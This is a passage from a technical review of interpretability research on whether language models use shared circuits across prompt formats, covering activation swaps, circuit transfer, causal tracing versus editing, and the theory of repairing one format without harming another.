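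On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66.4% on restaurant reviews. Across the other four models, the rate was above 90% in only two of the 19 combinations of model and task, and below 10% in 11. On Gemma-3-27B, the answer changed in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but in none on grammar.

In the successful cases, the model still answered with a word, never with "5", so the transferred activations changed the judgement without carrying over the rating format. The experiment would be more convincing with the opposite transfer, from a low rating to an item the model would normally accept. Without it, the experiment can't rule out that the activations simply make "Yes" more likely, regardless of how the model judges the item.

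Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the Task Formatters. They argue that because MNLI has three possible labels, the transferred judgement spreads across them and no label dominates. Yet the transfer worked in 99.1% of MNLI cases on Qwen2.5-7B and failed on several tasks with only two labels. For some of those tasks, they suggest that larger models have more selective formatters. They acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activity may itself be specific to the format in these cases.

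Their steering experiments make that possibility more plausible. They calculated the average difference between the activations for good and bad items in one task, then added this vector at the shared parts in another task. Adding a grammar vector to MNLI rating prompts raised the expected rating on Qwen2.5-7B from 2.75 to 4.94. But adding a sentence-similarity vector from yes/no prompts to rating prompts for the same task lowered the rating from 2.86 to 2.08. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector from yes/no prompts also lowered the rating, much as random vectors of the same length did.

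Feldhus and colleagues again attribute this failure to the formatter, but the rating formatter works well with vectors from rating prompts for other tasks. A simpler explanation is that the same heads and MLPs encode a good judgement in different directions in the two formats. If so, a vector might be able to change answers in one format while barely affecting the other. The yes/no vector had almost no effect on ratings in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, but it isn't clear that it would have changed their yes/no answers, so these results don't show that one format can be steered alone.

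Transferring activations from yes/no prompts to rating prompts also had little success. The expected rating rose for most items in 17 of 24 combinations, but in 22 of the 24, the model's actual rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception, reaching 4 or 5 in 58.1% of cases when rating the quality of chatbot responses.

Feldhus and colleagues also tried to read the judgement directly from a single direction in one shared head. If formatting spoils the answers, this reading should agree with human ratings better than the model's own ratings do. It did in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, but the expected rating, which needs only the model's output probabilities, agreed better than the direct reading in 13 of 15. All these readings came from rating prompts, so they don't show that the same judgement is available in every format.

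### Task heads in instructions and examples

Yang and colleagues' comparison of instructions with lists of examples gives better evidence that the two prompt styles share content as well as parts of the model. They used the logit lens to convert each attention head's output into words. They called a head a "lexical task head" if its ten most likely words included a description of the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. To count for a prompt style, a head had to pass this test on at least 10% of the prompts.

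In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 produces words such as "cities" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head produces "companies". Two tasks can therefore share a head even when it carries different information in each. The 73% overlap between prompt styles reflects more than the use of the same heads, because those heads also produce similar words in both styles.

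A control for the patching experiment supports this interpretation. Average outputs from either style improved the answers to a bare prompt, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect, even though related tasks share some heads. The 73% comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't directly measure the overlap between a format that works and one that fails.

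Failing prompts activate the shared lexical task heads more weakly. Yang and colleagues trace the effect to a second group, "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the lexical task heads in failing prompts, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and the model corrected some of its mistakes. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of 17 tasks, the number of active lexical task heads or the strength of their output rose along with accuracy.

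A prompt can also activate the heads for a different task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then ended with the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America" instead of the manufacturer, "Dodge". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, and prompts with this example activated the "country" heads more and the "producer" heads less.

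Sandoval proposed the same type of explanation for the decimal error, with the same parts active at different strengths, but here the researchers changed the strengths and observed the effect. The explanation is still only partial, because lexical task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and the two styles also use function vectors, which are task representations that they mostly don't share.

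The repair also needs the right strength. In a coding experiment, moderately boosting the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but a stronger boost made it repeat "Python Python". A permanent boost to shared heads would affect both failing prompts and those that already work, so it could easily be too strong for some of them.

### Whether one variant's circuit works on another

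A more direct test of shared computation is to trace a circuit on one version of a task and measure its faithfulness on another. Rai and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as adding numbers or remembering which object is in which box. Some variants changed the wording, and others changed the names or the number of items.

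Each of their 136 comparisons had three possible outcomes. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the circuit traced on the target variant, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the model, the task and the kind of variation. Two circuits traced on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random circuits. A typical pair of variants therefore shared almost as many edges as two samples of one variant, but most pairs did not transfer in both directions.

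Two results from the Llama model show that comparing overlaps can be misleading. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" had an overlap of only 0.35, yet the circuit from symbols had a faithfulness of 1.00 on the worded question, and the circuit from words had 0.90 on the symbols. In another task, the model had to identify who received a gift. The circuits for prompts with people's names and prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" had a slightly higher overlap of 0.38, but both failed to transfer, with faithfulness of 0.78 in one direction and 0.79 in the other.

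A "failure" can be mild, as with those scores, where the circuits still recovered more than three-quarters of the behaviour. Other failures were much larger. When Qwen had to track the contents of eight boxes, a circuit traced on questions about the third box had a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit traced on questions about the eighth.

Circuits can transfer in only one direction when one contains most of what the other needs. In the Llama model, a circuit traced on gift sentences with three names had a faithfulness of 0.98 on sentences with two, but the two-name circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. Similarly, if one prompt format requires extra steps, its circuit may work for the simpler format, while the simpler format's circuit may not work for it. A single overlap figure can't show this difference because it is the same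 in both directions.

Rai and colleagues also warn against tracing one circuit from a mixture of prompts. On Llama, a circuit traced on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit traced on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its edges appeared in both separate circuits, and most of the rest came from one or the other, so the mixed circuit had just combined them. A researcher who pooled two formats could find a highly faithful circuit and wrongly conclude that the formats share a mechanism.

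To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose "data-driven circuit discovery", which groups examples by their individual edge scores and then traces a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks without being given task labels. Within a task, it also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. It was much less useful for the other pairs, where its circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Applying the method to a mixture of two formats could suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for them, but researchers would still need to test the resulting circuits on both formats.

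### Shared computation or generic machinery

High overlap between two formats may come from parts that the model uses to answer almost any question. Feldhus and colleagues checked for this by tracing circuits for two kinds of factual question that do not ask for a judgement of quality. With 200 edges kept, the circuit for true/false claims included 78–92% of Gemma-3-12B's Latent Evaluator and 49–64% of Qwen2.5-7B's. For yes/no questions that require several facts, the shares were about 76% for Gemma and 82–90% for Qwen. Chance alone would give about 5%.

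Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the second kind of question also requires evaluation. They may be right, but parts that gather information from a question and carry it to the answer position would give the same result. At least half of the Latent Evaluator, and probably more, is therefore not specific to judging quality, so not all of the overlap between the rating and yes/no circuits counts as evidence of a shared judgement.

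Overlap between the two formats' circuits is better evidence of a task-specific computation if it clearly exceeds the overlap with unrelated questions in the same formats, if each format's circuit works on the other, and if the task's information can be moved between formats without moving the format itself. Yang and colleagues come closest to meeting the last condition, since both styles supply a similar signal and a related task does not. In Feldhus and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B meets that condition in one direction, but most other combinations of model and task don't meet it.

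These conditions matter for a repair. Editing a computation that only the two formats share could affect both but might leave the model's other abilities alone. Editing components that many tasks use could also damage unrelated tasks. Finding a part in a circuit also doesn't show that the model needs it. On Gemma-3-12B, the true/false circuit contained most of the Latent Evaluator, but removing seven of its parts reduced true/false accuracy by only one point.

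## Swapping activations between formats

Tracing a circuit in each format shows which parts the formats share, but not whether an activation from one format would work in the other. A swap tests this by running the same question in both formats and patching an activation from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). If the answer changes, the two activations differed in a way that can affect it.

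Feature overlap can't predict the outcome, because a swap also exchanges the strengths of the shared features, and later layers may ignore whatever differs.

A successful swap means different things at different layers. Copying the final token's vector at the last layer gives the recipient exactly the donor's next-token probabilities, so this swap always works and reveals nothing about how the model processes either format. A swap in a late layer may likewise only transfer an answer that the model has already computed in the donor run. One check is to use a donor run that answers a different question in the same format. If a vector from the working format's run on 7.85 against 7.9, where the second number is larger, also corrected the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, where the first is larger, it would have to carry something more general than the answer.

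### Matching tokens between prompts

Sandoval matched tokens by counting from the start of the prompt, which pairs the wrong tokens when one format begins with extra text. Other researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem, all of which have drawbacks.

One way to swap activations between formats is to match tokens by content. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) used a learned prefix of m tokens to change models' verdicts on syllogisms, and matched token i of the plain prompt to token i + m of the prefixed one. In one group of 24 cases, copying the activations of every prompt token from the plain run at one layer undid 79% of the change in Gemma's score. Copying only the answer token's activations undid 1%, and copying only the syllogism's undid almost nothing. Testing only those two sites would have wrongly suggested that the layer didn't matter.

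But copying activations at every token can make the test trivial. If the whole residual stream comes from the donor, the later layers just finish the donor's run. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore restricts such swaps to the last token before the model's choice. In the syllogism experiment, the prefix stayed in place and later layers could still read it, so the result is somewhat more informative.

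For swaps at other positions, *Temporal Preference Concepts* uses the section headings that its prompts share as anchors. A token at position p, between anchors a and b in one prompt, goes to this position between the matching anchors a′ and b′ in the other:

p′ = a′ + (p − a)(b′ − a′) / (b − a)

If a section runs from token 10 to token 20 in one prompt and from 12 to 17 in the other, token 14 goes to position 14. This puts each vector in the right section but not necessarily on the right word. It also requires headings that appear in both prompts, and a chat template and a bare "Q:" share none.

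*What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, avoids the problem of unequal prompt lengths by keeping only prompts with the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets. Few pairs of formats would pass that filter. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) instead copies vectors from a step-by-step solution into the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Every prompt has a last token, but its function may differ between formats, for example when one prompt ends with "Answer:" and the other with an answer key for lettered options.

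A researcher can also add the same token to both prompts and swap the activations at that token. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), the choice of placeholder token made little difference as long as it was neutral, but inserting the vector further from the placeholder worked less well.

### Disturbance and compensation

Even a well-aligned swap puts a vector into a run where every other position still reflects the recipient's format. That combination may never occur on an ordinary prompt, so the answer could change because the swap disrupted the model's computation.

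*When Chain-of-Thought Fails* includes a control in which noise gradually replaced the direction of the donor's vector. The success rate in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to 20.7%, so most of the successes depended on what the donor's vector contained, but about a fifth did not.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two more specific controls: taking the donor vector from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and patching randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. A swap counts as evidence for the circuit only if it has a larger effect than both controls. For two formats, the most useful equivalent would be a donor prompt with the same question in the recipient's own format, worded slightly differently. If that changed the answer as often as a donor in the other format, the donor's format wouldn't matter.

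A swap can also fail even when the model uses the swapped part, because later layers reread the recipient prompt's other tokens and may restore the original answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) also cites earlier findings that models can have partly redundant backup circuits and that some parts compensate when researchers disable others. Overwriting the same position at several consecutive layers makes such recovery less likely.

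### StateSwap

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped activations between two prompts that differ by about one word. Both prompts asked a model to reason step by step about a multiple-choice question and then pick out either the correct options (the support wording) or the wrong ones (the elimination wording). Gao and colleagues padded the instructions to equal length and ended each prompt with the same new token, which the models had never been trained on. They then replaced this token's residual stream vector with the one from the other wording, in layers 11–20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21–40 of GLM-4-9B.

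The table gives percentages before and after the swap for 4,607 questions from MMLU and 1,015 Chinese medical questions (MedQA-CH). Agreement is a Jaccard index over questions, not features. It is the number of questions answered correctly under both wordings divided by the number answered correctly under at least one. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, support | Accuracy, elimination | Agreement | Right under one wording only |
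|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.52 → 66.53 | 65.38 → 66.31 | 75.46 → 76.63 | 18.3 → 17.6 |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.12 → 80.26 | 74.36 → 77.45 | 78.10 → 81.58 | 18.6 → 16.0 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.47 → 69.21 | 68.74 → 72.36 | 72.96 → 78.21 | 21.1 → 17.3 |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.91 → 76.82 | 73.54 → 77.92 | 78.67 → 82.48 | 17.8 → 14.9 |

The swap raised all eight accuracies, which doesn't look like one wording's decision moving to the other. If the decision had moved, each wording's accuracy should have shifted towards the other's original value. On MMLU, GLM's accuracy with elimination prompts should have fallen from 68.74% towards the support prompts' 66.47%, but it rose to 72.36%.

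A swapped run may benefit from combining two instructions, one in the text and the other in the new token's vector, as if the model had been asked both ways. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 80.26% on support prompts with swapped vectors and 80.20% with a plain vote over both wordings without any swap. A vote over the two swapped versions did slightly better than the plain vote, by about 14 questions for Qwen and 6 for GLM.

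The scoring could also contribute to the gains. Gao and colleagues tested each wording in two paraphrases and counted a question as right only if the model got both right, so a swap that just made the paraphrases agree more often could raise accuracy. A run also counted as right if the true answer was among the options it listed as correct, which rewards listing more options. That seems less likely to explain the gains, because the swaps were slightly more likely to increase the number of wrong options the model ruled out than to reduce it.

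Gao and colleagues compared the text of the responses before and after each intervention, on a scale where 1 means almost no change. The median was 0.88 for the swap, 0.66 when they set the vector to zero, and 0.62 when they replaced it with a random one from other prompts. The swap was therefore much less disruptive than either control. But they drew the random vectors separately at each layer, so the model received a sequence that no single prompt would produce. Swapping between the two paraphrases of the same wording would have been a better control, and the experiment already had the prompts for it.

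In another control, Gao and colleagues left out the new token and swapped the vector at the prompt's own final token. The median similarity was 0.98, so the responses barely changed. They conclude that the new token is a more effective place to intervene. The result also suggests that the experiment is better evidence of what can be done through an added token than of where these models normally represent the difference between the wordings.

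The new token's position also matters. When it came before the answer options or before the question, over 95% of the swapped runs produced incoherent or unusable output. Gao and colleagues infer that the token has to come after the full question. But the misplaced token itself might have caused the failures, and ruling that out would require showing that the model still answers normally with the token in those positions and no swap. They did check that adding the token at the end hardly affects which option the models prefer.

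### Separation by layer in StateSwap

Gao and colleagues chose the layers for the swap by how clearly the new token's vectors separated the two wordings. In both models, they report that separation was weak in early layers, strongest in intermediate layers and weaker towards the end. The weak early separation results from the design, although the profile looks like the reverse of Sandoval's account. The new token starts with the same vector in both prompts, and only attention to earlier tokens can make the two versions differ. Weak separation in the first layers therefore shows that this information takes some layers to arrive, not that the model processes the wordings alike.

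It is doubtful that the wordings mix again in GLM's late layers. Gao and colleagues selected every layer whose separation score was at least 80% of the highest, and in GLM these were layers 21 to 40. Layer 40 is the last, so if they applied the rule as described, separation at the output was still at least 80% of its peak. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the score falls below 80% of its peak after layer 20. But the plots of Qwen's late layers still show some separation, and they use only six of the vector's 3,584 coordinates, so a probe on the whole vector might separate the wordings as well as in earlier layers.

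In preliminary tests, the pattern across layers was different for other pairs of prompts. English and Chinese versions of an instruction remained easy to tell apart in shallow through deep layers, while prompts for a direct answer and prompts for explicit reasoning differed most in middle and late layers.

Separation between the wordings was also a poor guide to how much a swap changed the output. Gao and colleagues swapped activations in different parts of Qwen and measured the shift in its output probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average was 1.49 for layers 11–20, but 1.63 for layers 3–5 and 1.64 for layers 25–28, where the wordings separate less. They prefer the middle layers because the effects there were less extreme. The figures for the early and late layers deserve checking before anyone relies on them, because they are so similar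 and have an identical 90th percentile of 6.832.

### Heads that drive the answer and heads that ignore the format

The parts of a model that look most alike across formats may not produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues tested this on seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as a list of examples in English, a list in French or Spanish, and a set of multiple-choice questions.

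Every attention head was ranked in two ways. The causal ranking used prompts whose pattern had been broken by pairing words at random ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →"). A head ranked high if inserting its average output from intact prompts made the right answer, "Dirty", more likely. The invariance ranking compared a head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head ranked high if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever their format.

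The two top-20 lists shared no heads in Llama-3.1-70B, one each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and four in Qwen2.5-7B. The lists overlap more further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, nearly three times the number expected by chance. So heads unaffected by the format are somewhat more likely than others to affect the answer, but the strongest heads on each measure are mostly different.

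Adding up the outputs of the top causal heads gives a function vector, and adding up those of the top invariant heads gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. The multiple-choice vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word, so the difference isn't just because one format calls for a word and the other for a letter.

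The difference is clear when the vectors steer a prompt with two competing tasks. The prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B examples of English antonyms, then English words translated into French, and finally the word "salty". Without steering, the model assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

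| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French examples encoded both the task and the language, since "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux". The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly encoded the bracket that precedes a lettered answer.

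Across relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the source and target formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength using antonym prompts, so "salty" is a favourable example. Concept vectors also had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

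Swapping activations between formats worked much better in some directions than in others. The entries below give the largest gain in the correct answer's probability from patching any single attention head in Llama-3.1-70B.

| Donor format | Recipient format | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| French examples | English examples | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English examples | 0.23 |
| English examples | French examples | 0.22 |
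| Multiple choice | French examples | 0.12 |
| English examples | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French examples | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

None of the top five heads in any direction was among the top five invariant heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the function-vector heads are the main cause of the answer in all formats. The evidence for this is weak when multiple choice is the recipient, where the gains were only 0.01 and 0.02. A multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to find the option that matches its answer, and a head's output from a list of examples may not help with that step. Circuits can transfer in only one direction for the same reason. Feldhus and colleagues also got uneven results when they tried to move judgements between rating and yes/no prompts.

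The successful transfers of head outputs from multiple choice to English examples are surprising because the two formats' function vectors are nearly orthogonal. The vectors might share a small component that has a large effect, or later layers might respond to both directions.

Three heads in Llama-3.1-70B ranked among the ten most causal in every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs differed between relations. For the same relation, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Disabling one of these heads could affect all formats, while changing one direction in its output might affect only one, so counting shared heads isn't enough to tell whether a change would affect one format or all of them.

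### Whether finding a behaviour shows where to change it

It seems reasonable to locate the cause of an error first and then repair the model there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave an early and influential reason to doubt that this works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and located each with causal tracing:

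1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.1%.
3. Restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then edited each fact at different layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work. The correlation between edit success and how much restoring a layer's activations helped was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

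These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

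Their explanation is that tracing finds where a run carries the information, but an edit elsewhere can override it. A layer can therefore be a good place to change a fact even if the model doesn't normally store the fact there.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a behaviour's location, has a similar weakness. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same at random heads usually had little effect. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as tuning every layer. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own.

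This objection applies most strongly to trained edits, which can push the model towards a desired output from almost any site. A swap is more constrained because it can insert only activations the model computed on another prompt. Sandoval's layer-10 patch is therefore better evidence of location than a trained vector at layer 10 would be, though the alignment problem remains.

Later results are mixed on whether tracing scores predict editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream. Edits in Dream kept working beyond the layers that tracing picked out. These correlations use averages over many facts, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing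 finds the best layer for each fact.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports an ablation of eight heads selected only on symbolic yes/no prompts. The ablation lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task written in ordinary language, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. Heads found in one format can therefore matter in another, but the result doesn't show that changing them could repair an error, since it is easier to damage a head than to improve it.

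Selecting heads by what a probe can read from them seems less reliable than selecting them by their effect on the output. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads whose activations best revealed whether an answer was correct brought little or no improvement in mathematics, and sometimes made the model worse. Steering heads selected for their effect gave consistent gains.

### Feature scores and the effects of interventions

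The same gap appears with SAE features, which researchers usually select by scoring how their activity varies with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) showed that these scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do, and measured how badly they predict it.

A simplified version of the argument uses two coordinates that always have the same value on ordinary prompts. Suppose the model's output copies the second coordinate. A regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but changing the first coordinate alone has no effect. More ordinary prompts wouldn't help, because the coordinates are equal on all of them, so they can't show what happens when an intervention changes only one.

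Researchers with access to the model's weights can get this information from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. For an edit Δ and an output F, the estimated effect, averaged over prompts, is

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

This is the same kind of product that edge attribution patching uses, and it takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared it with predictions from linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama they used SAEs from Llama Scope, which Sandoval also used.

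In single-feature ablations, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero always counted as a miss. On three of the four models, it predicted little or no effect for 39–42% of the features where the gradient predicted one. The probe read only the last token, where most of these features were never active. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt largely avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

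In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. For every model and task, features selected by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those selected by correlation or probe weight.

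Sandoval's top-20 lists and amplification ratios are observational scores of this kind. Calculating an amplified feature's gradient in both formats would take little compute and would show whether the feature pushes towards the wrong answer. It would also give a first estimate of whether editing a shared feature affects both formats.

The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features selected by their discovery score to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 65–74% of them. Testing a small edit first may be the best way to predict the effect of a larger one. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), the response to weak steering was by far the most useful predictor of the response to stronger steering, while knowing where the model represented a fact added little.

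## When shared features prevent a change to one format alone: the theory

Sandoval argues from shared features to unavoidable damage: because both formats use the same features, nobody can remove the error without harming correct answers too. For a format A that fails and a format B that works, the full argument needs five premises:

1. At some layer, A and B activate mostly the same features.
2. The features that cause A's error are among the shared ones.
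3. Only a change to those features can remove the error.
4. A change to a shared feature changes it in both formats.
5. B needs the feature at its present strength to answer correctly.

If all five premises are true, any repair of A damages B. A count of shared features directly supports only the first. It gives the second some support, because if 16 of A's top 20 features are also in B's list, a cause picked at random from A's list would have an 80% chance of being shared. But a feature active only in the failing format is more likely to be the cause than a random one. The other premises depend on the kind of edit. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

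### One feature at two strengths

Suppose a feature has a strength of 15 in format A and 10 in format B, close to the 15.1 and 9.8 that Sandoval reports for one feature, and that the extra strength causes A's error. The formats share this feature completely. Setting it to zero changes both of them, but capping it at 10 removes only the excess:

h′ = h − max(0, z − 10) d

Here h is the activation, z is the feature's strength, and d is its direction. The cap lowers A from 15 to 10 and leaves B at 10, and it can be applied without knowing which format the prompt uses. Premise 4, that a change to a shared feature changes both formats, is therefore false for this edit, though it would be true for an edit that halved the feature everywhere.

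A real feature's strength varies from prompt to prompt. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in each format, a cap at 10 lowers the average strength by 5.0 in A and 0.8 in B, and it changes the strength on half of B's prompts. A cap at 13 affects only 7% of B's prompts but lowers A's average by just 2.2. If the standard deviation were 6, no cap would separate the formats well, even though both would still use the same feature.

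*GAPS* (2026), a steering method, applies a similar test to individual neurons. It fits one normal distribution to a neuron's values during desired behaviour and another to its values during undesired behaviour, then steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the second. In the example, the threshold would be 12.5, and about 11% of each format's prompts would fall on the wrong side.

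The cap would harm any other prompt where the feature's value should be above 10. Suppose the feature makes the model read the digits after the point as a whole number. That is a mistake for decimals but correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. A researcher who tested the cap only on decimals, in both formats, would miss this damage.

The opposite repair, raising a feature that is too weak in A, is riskier. Sandoval found one feature that was weaker in the failing run, at 6.8 against 19.0. Most features are inactive on most prompts, so setting a minimum of 19 for it would switch it on almost everywhere. The edit would have to apply only where the feature is already active.

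### Separate features with overlapping directions

A change to one format can affect another even if the two share no features. Suppose format A uses a feature with unit direction d₁, format B uses one with unit direction d₂, and the cosine between them is 0.3. To repair A, a researcher projects d₁ out of every activation. If B's activation is 10d₂, its component along d₁ is 3, so the projection subtracts 3d₁. This lowers the component along d₂ by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, from 10 to 9.1, a loss of 0.3² = 9%. The loss would be 36% at a cosine of 0.6 and 100% if the directions were exactly opposite.

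Premise 1 is false here, because the formats share no features, yet the repair still changes B.

The damage also depends on how the researcher removes the feature. Subtracting only the strength that an SAE assigns to the first feature would leave B unchanged, because that feature is inactive in B. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two features as

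I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the cosine, π is how often both features are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. Features that are never active together have zero interference, however similar their directions. But this measure describes how features combine in an SAE's reconstruction. A projection removes everything along d₁, including the part that comes from d₂, so it can harm B even when I is zero.

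A different linear edit avoids the loss. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show that a linear map can remove one direction and preserve another exactly, unless the two lie on the same line. In this example, one such map is

h′ = h − (w·h) d₁, with w = (d₁ − 0.3d₂) / 0.91

Because w is at right angles to d₂, the map leaves B's activation unchanged. But it lengthens some other activations, by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − ρ²). This maximum is 1.05 when the cosine ρ is 0.3, 2.3 when it is 0.9, and 7.1 when it is 0.99.

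The map protects only the directions the researcher chooses. If a model has more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, the map generally can't protect them all. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive an upper bound on an intervention's average spill-over. The bound grows with the average squared cosine between features, which can't be arbitrarily small. For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a standard result they cite implies that a feature's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least 7 on average. Having 78 neighbours at a cosine of 0.3 would give about the same total, although most of the other features will be inactive on any given prompt.

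Miller and colleagues also trained an SAE with a penalty on these cosines and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it. Swapping first-name features then had fewer side effects, and the model didn't get worse at arithmetic. Training can therefore reduce interference, but the result doesn't show how much an ordinary model has.

### How later layers treat a small loss

Later layers can amplify or dampen the effect of B's 9% loss. For example, if r is the reading along d₂, the projection might lower it from 10 to 9.1. An MLP neuron that computes max(0, r − 9.5) then goes from 0.5 to 0. One that computes max(0, r − 5) goes from 5 to 4.1, a loss of 18%, and one that computes max(0, 8 − r) stays at 0. Even if the next-token scores change, the answer stays the same as long as the same token scores highest. We therefore can't predict B's accuracy after the edit from the cosine or the 91%.

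A researcher can also keep the shared direction and change only the parameters that read it. Samanta and colleagues tested this in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with two of the features in exactly opposite directions. Removing the line those two share to suppress the first feature raised the error on the second from 0.020 to 0.046. Retraining only the weights and bias that read the first feature suppressed it just as well and left the second feature's error at 0.020.

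This result contradicts premise 3, that a repair has to change the shared features. It may be harder to reproduce in a language model, because each output of the autoencoder has its own weights, while the same heads and MLPs in a transformer may read a feature for both formats. The suppressed signal also remained in the autoencoder, and restoring one bias largely recovered it. That would be a serious weakness if the aim were to delete information, but a format repair only has to correct the answers.

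### Detecting the format before editing

A gate applies an edit only when a detector finds format A:

h′ = h + gΔ

Here Δ is the edit, and g is 1 if the detector classifies the prompt as format A and 0 otherwise. With a perfect detector, B's activations don't change, even if the two formats share every feature, so premise 4 fails again.

Real detectors make mistakes. If one misclassifies 2% of B's prompts as A, and the edit lowers accuracy on those prompts by 30 percentage points, B's overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, compared with 30 points without the gate.

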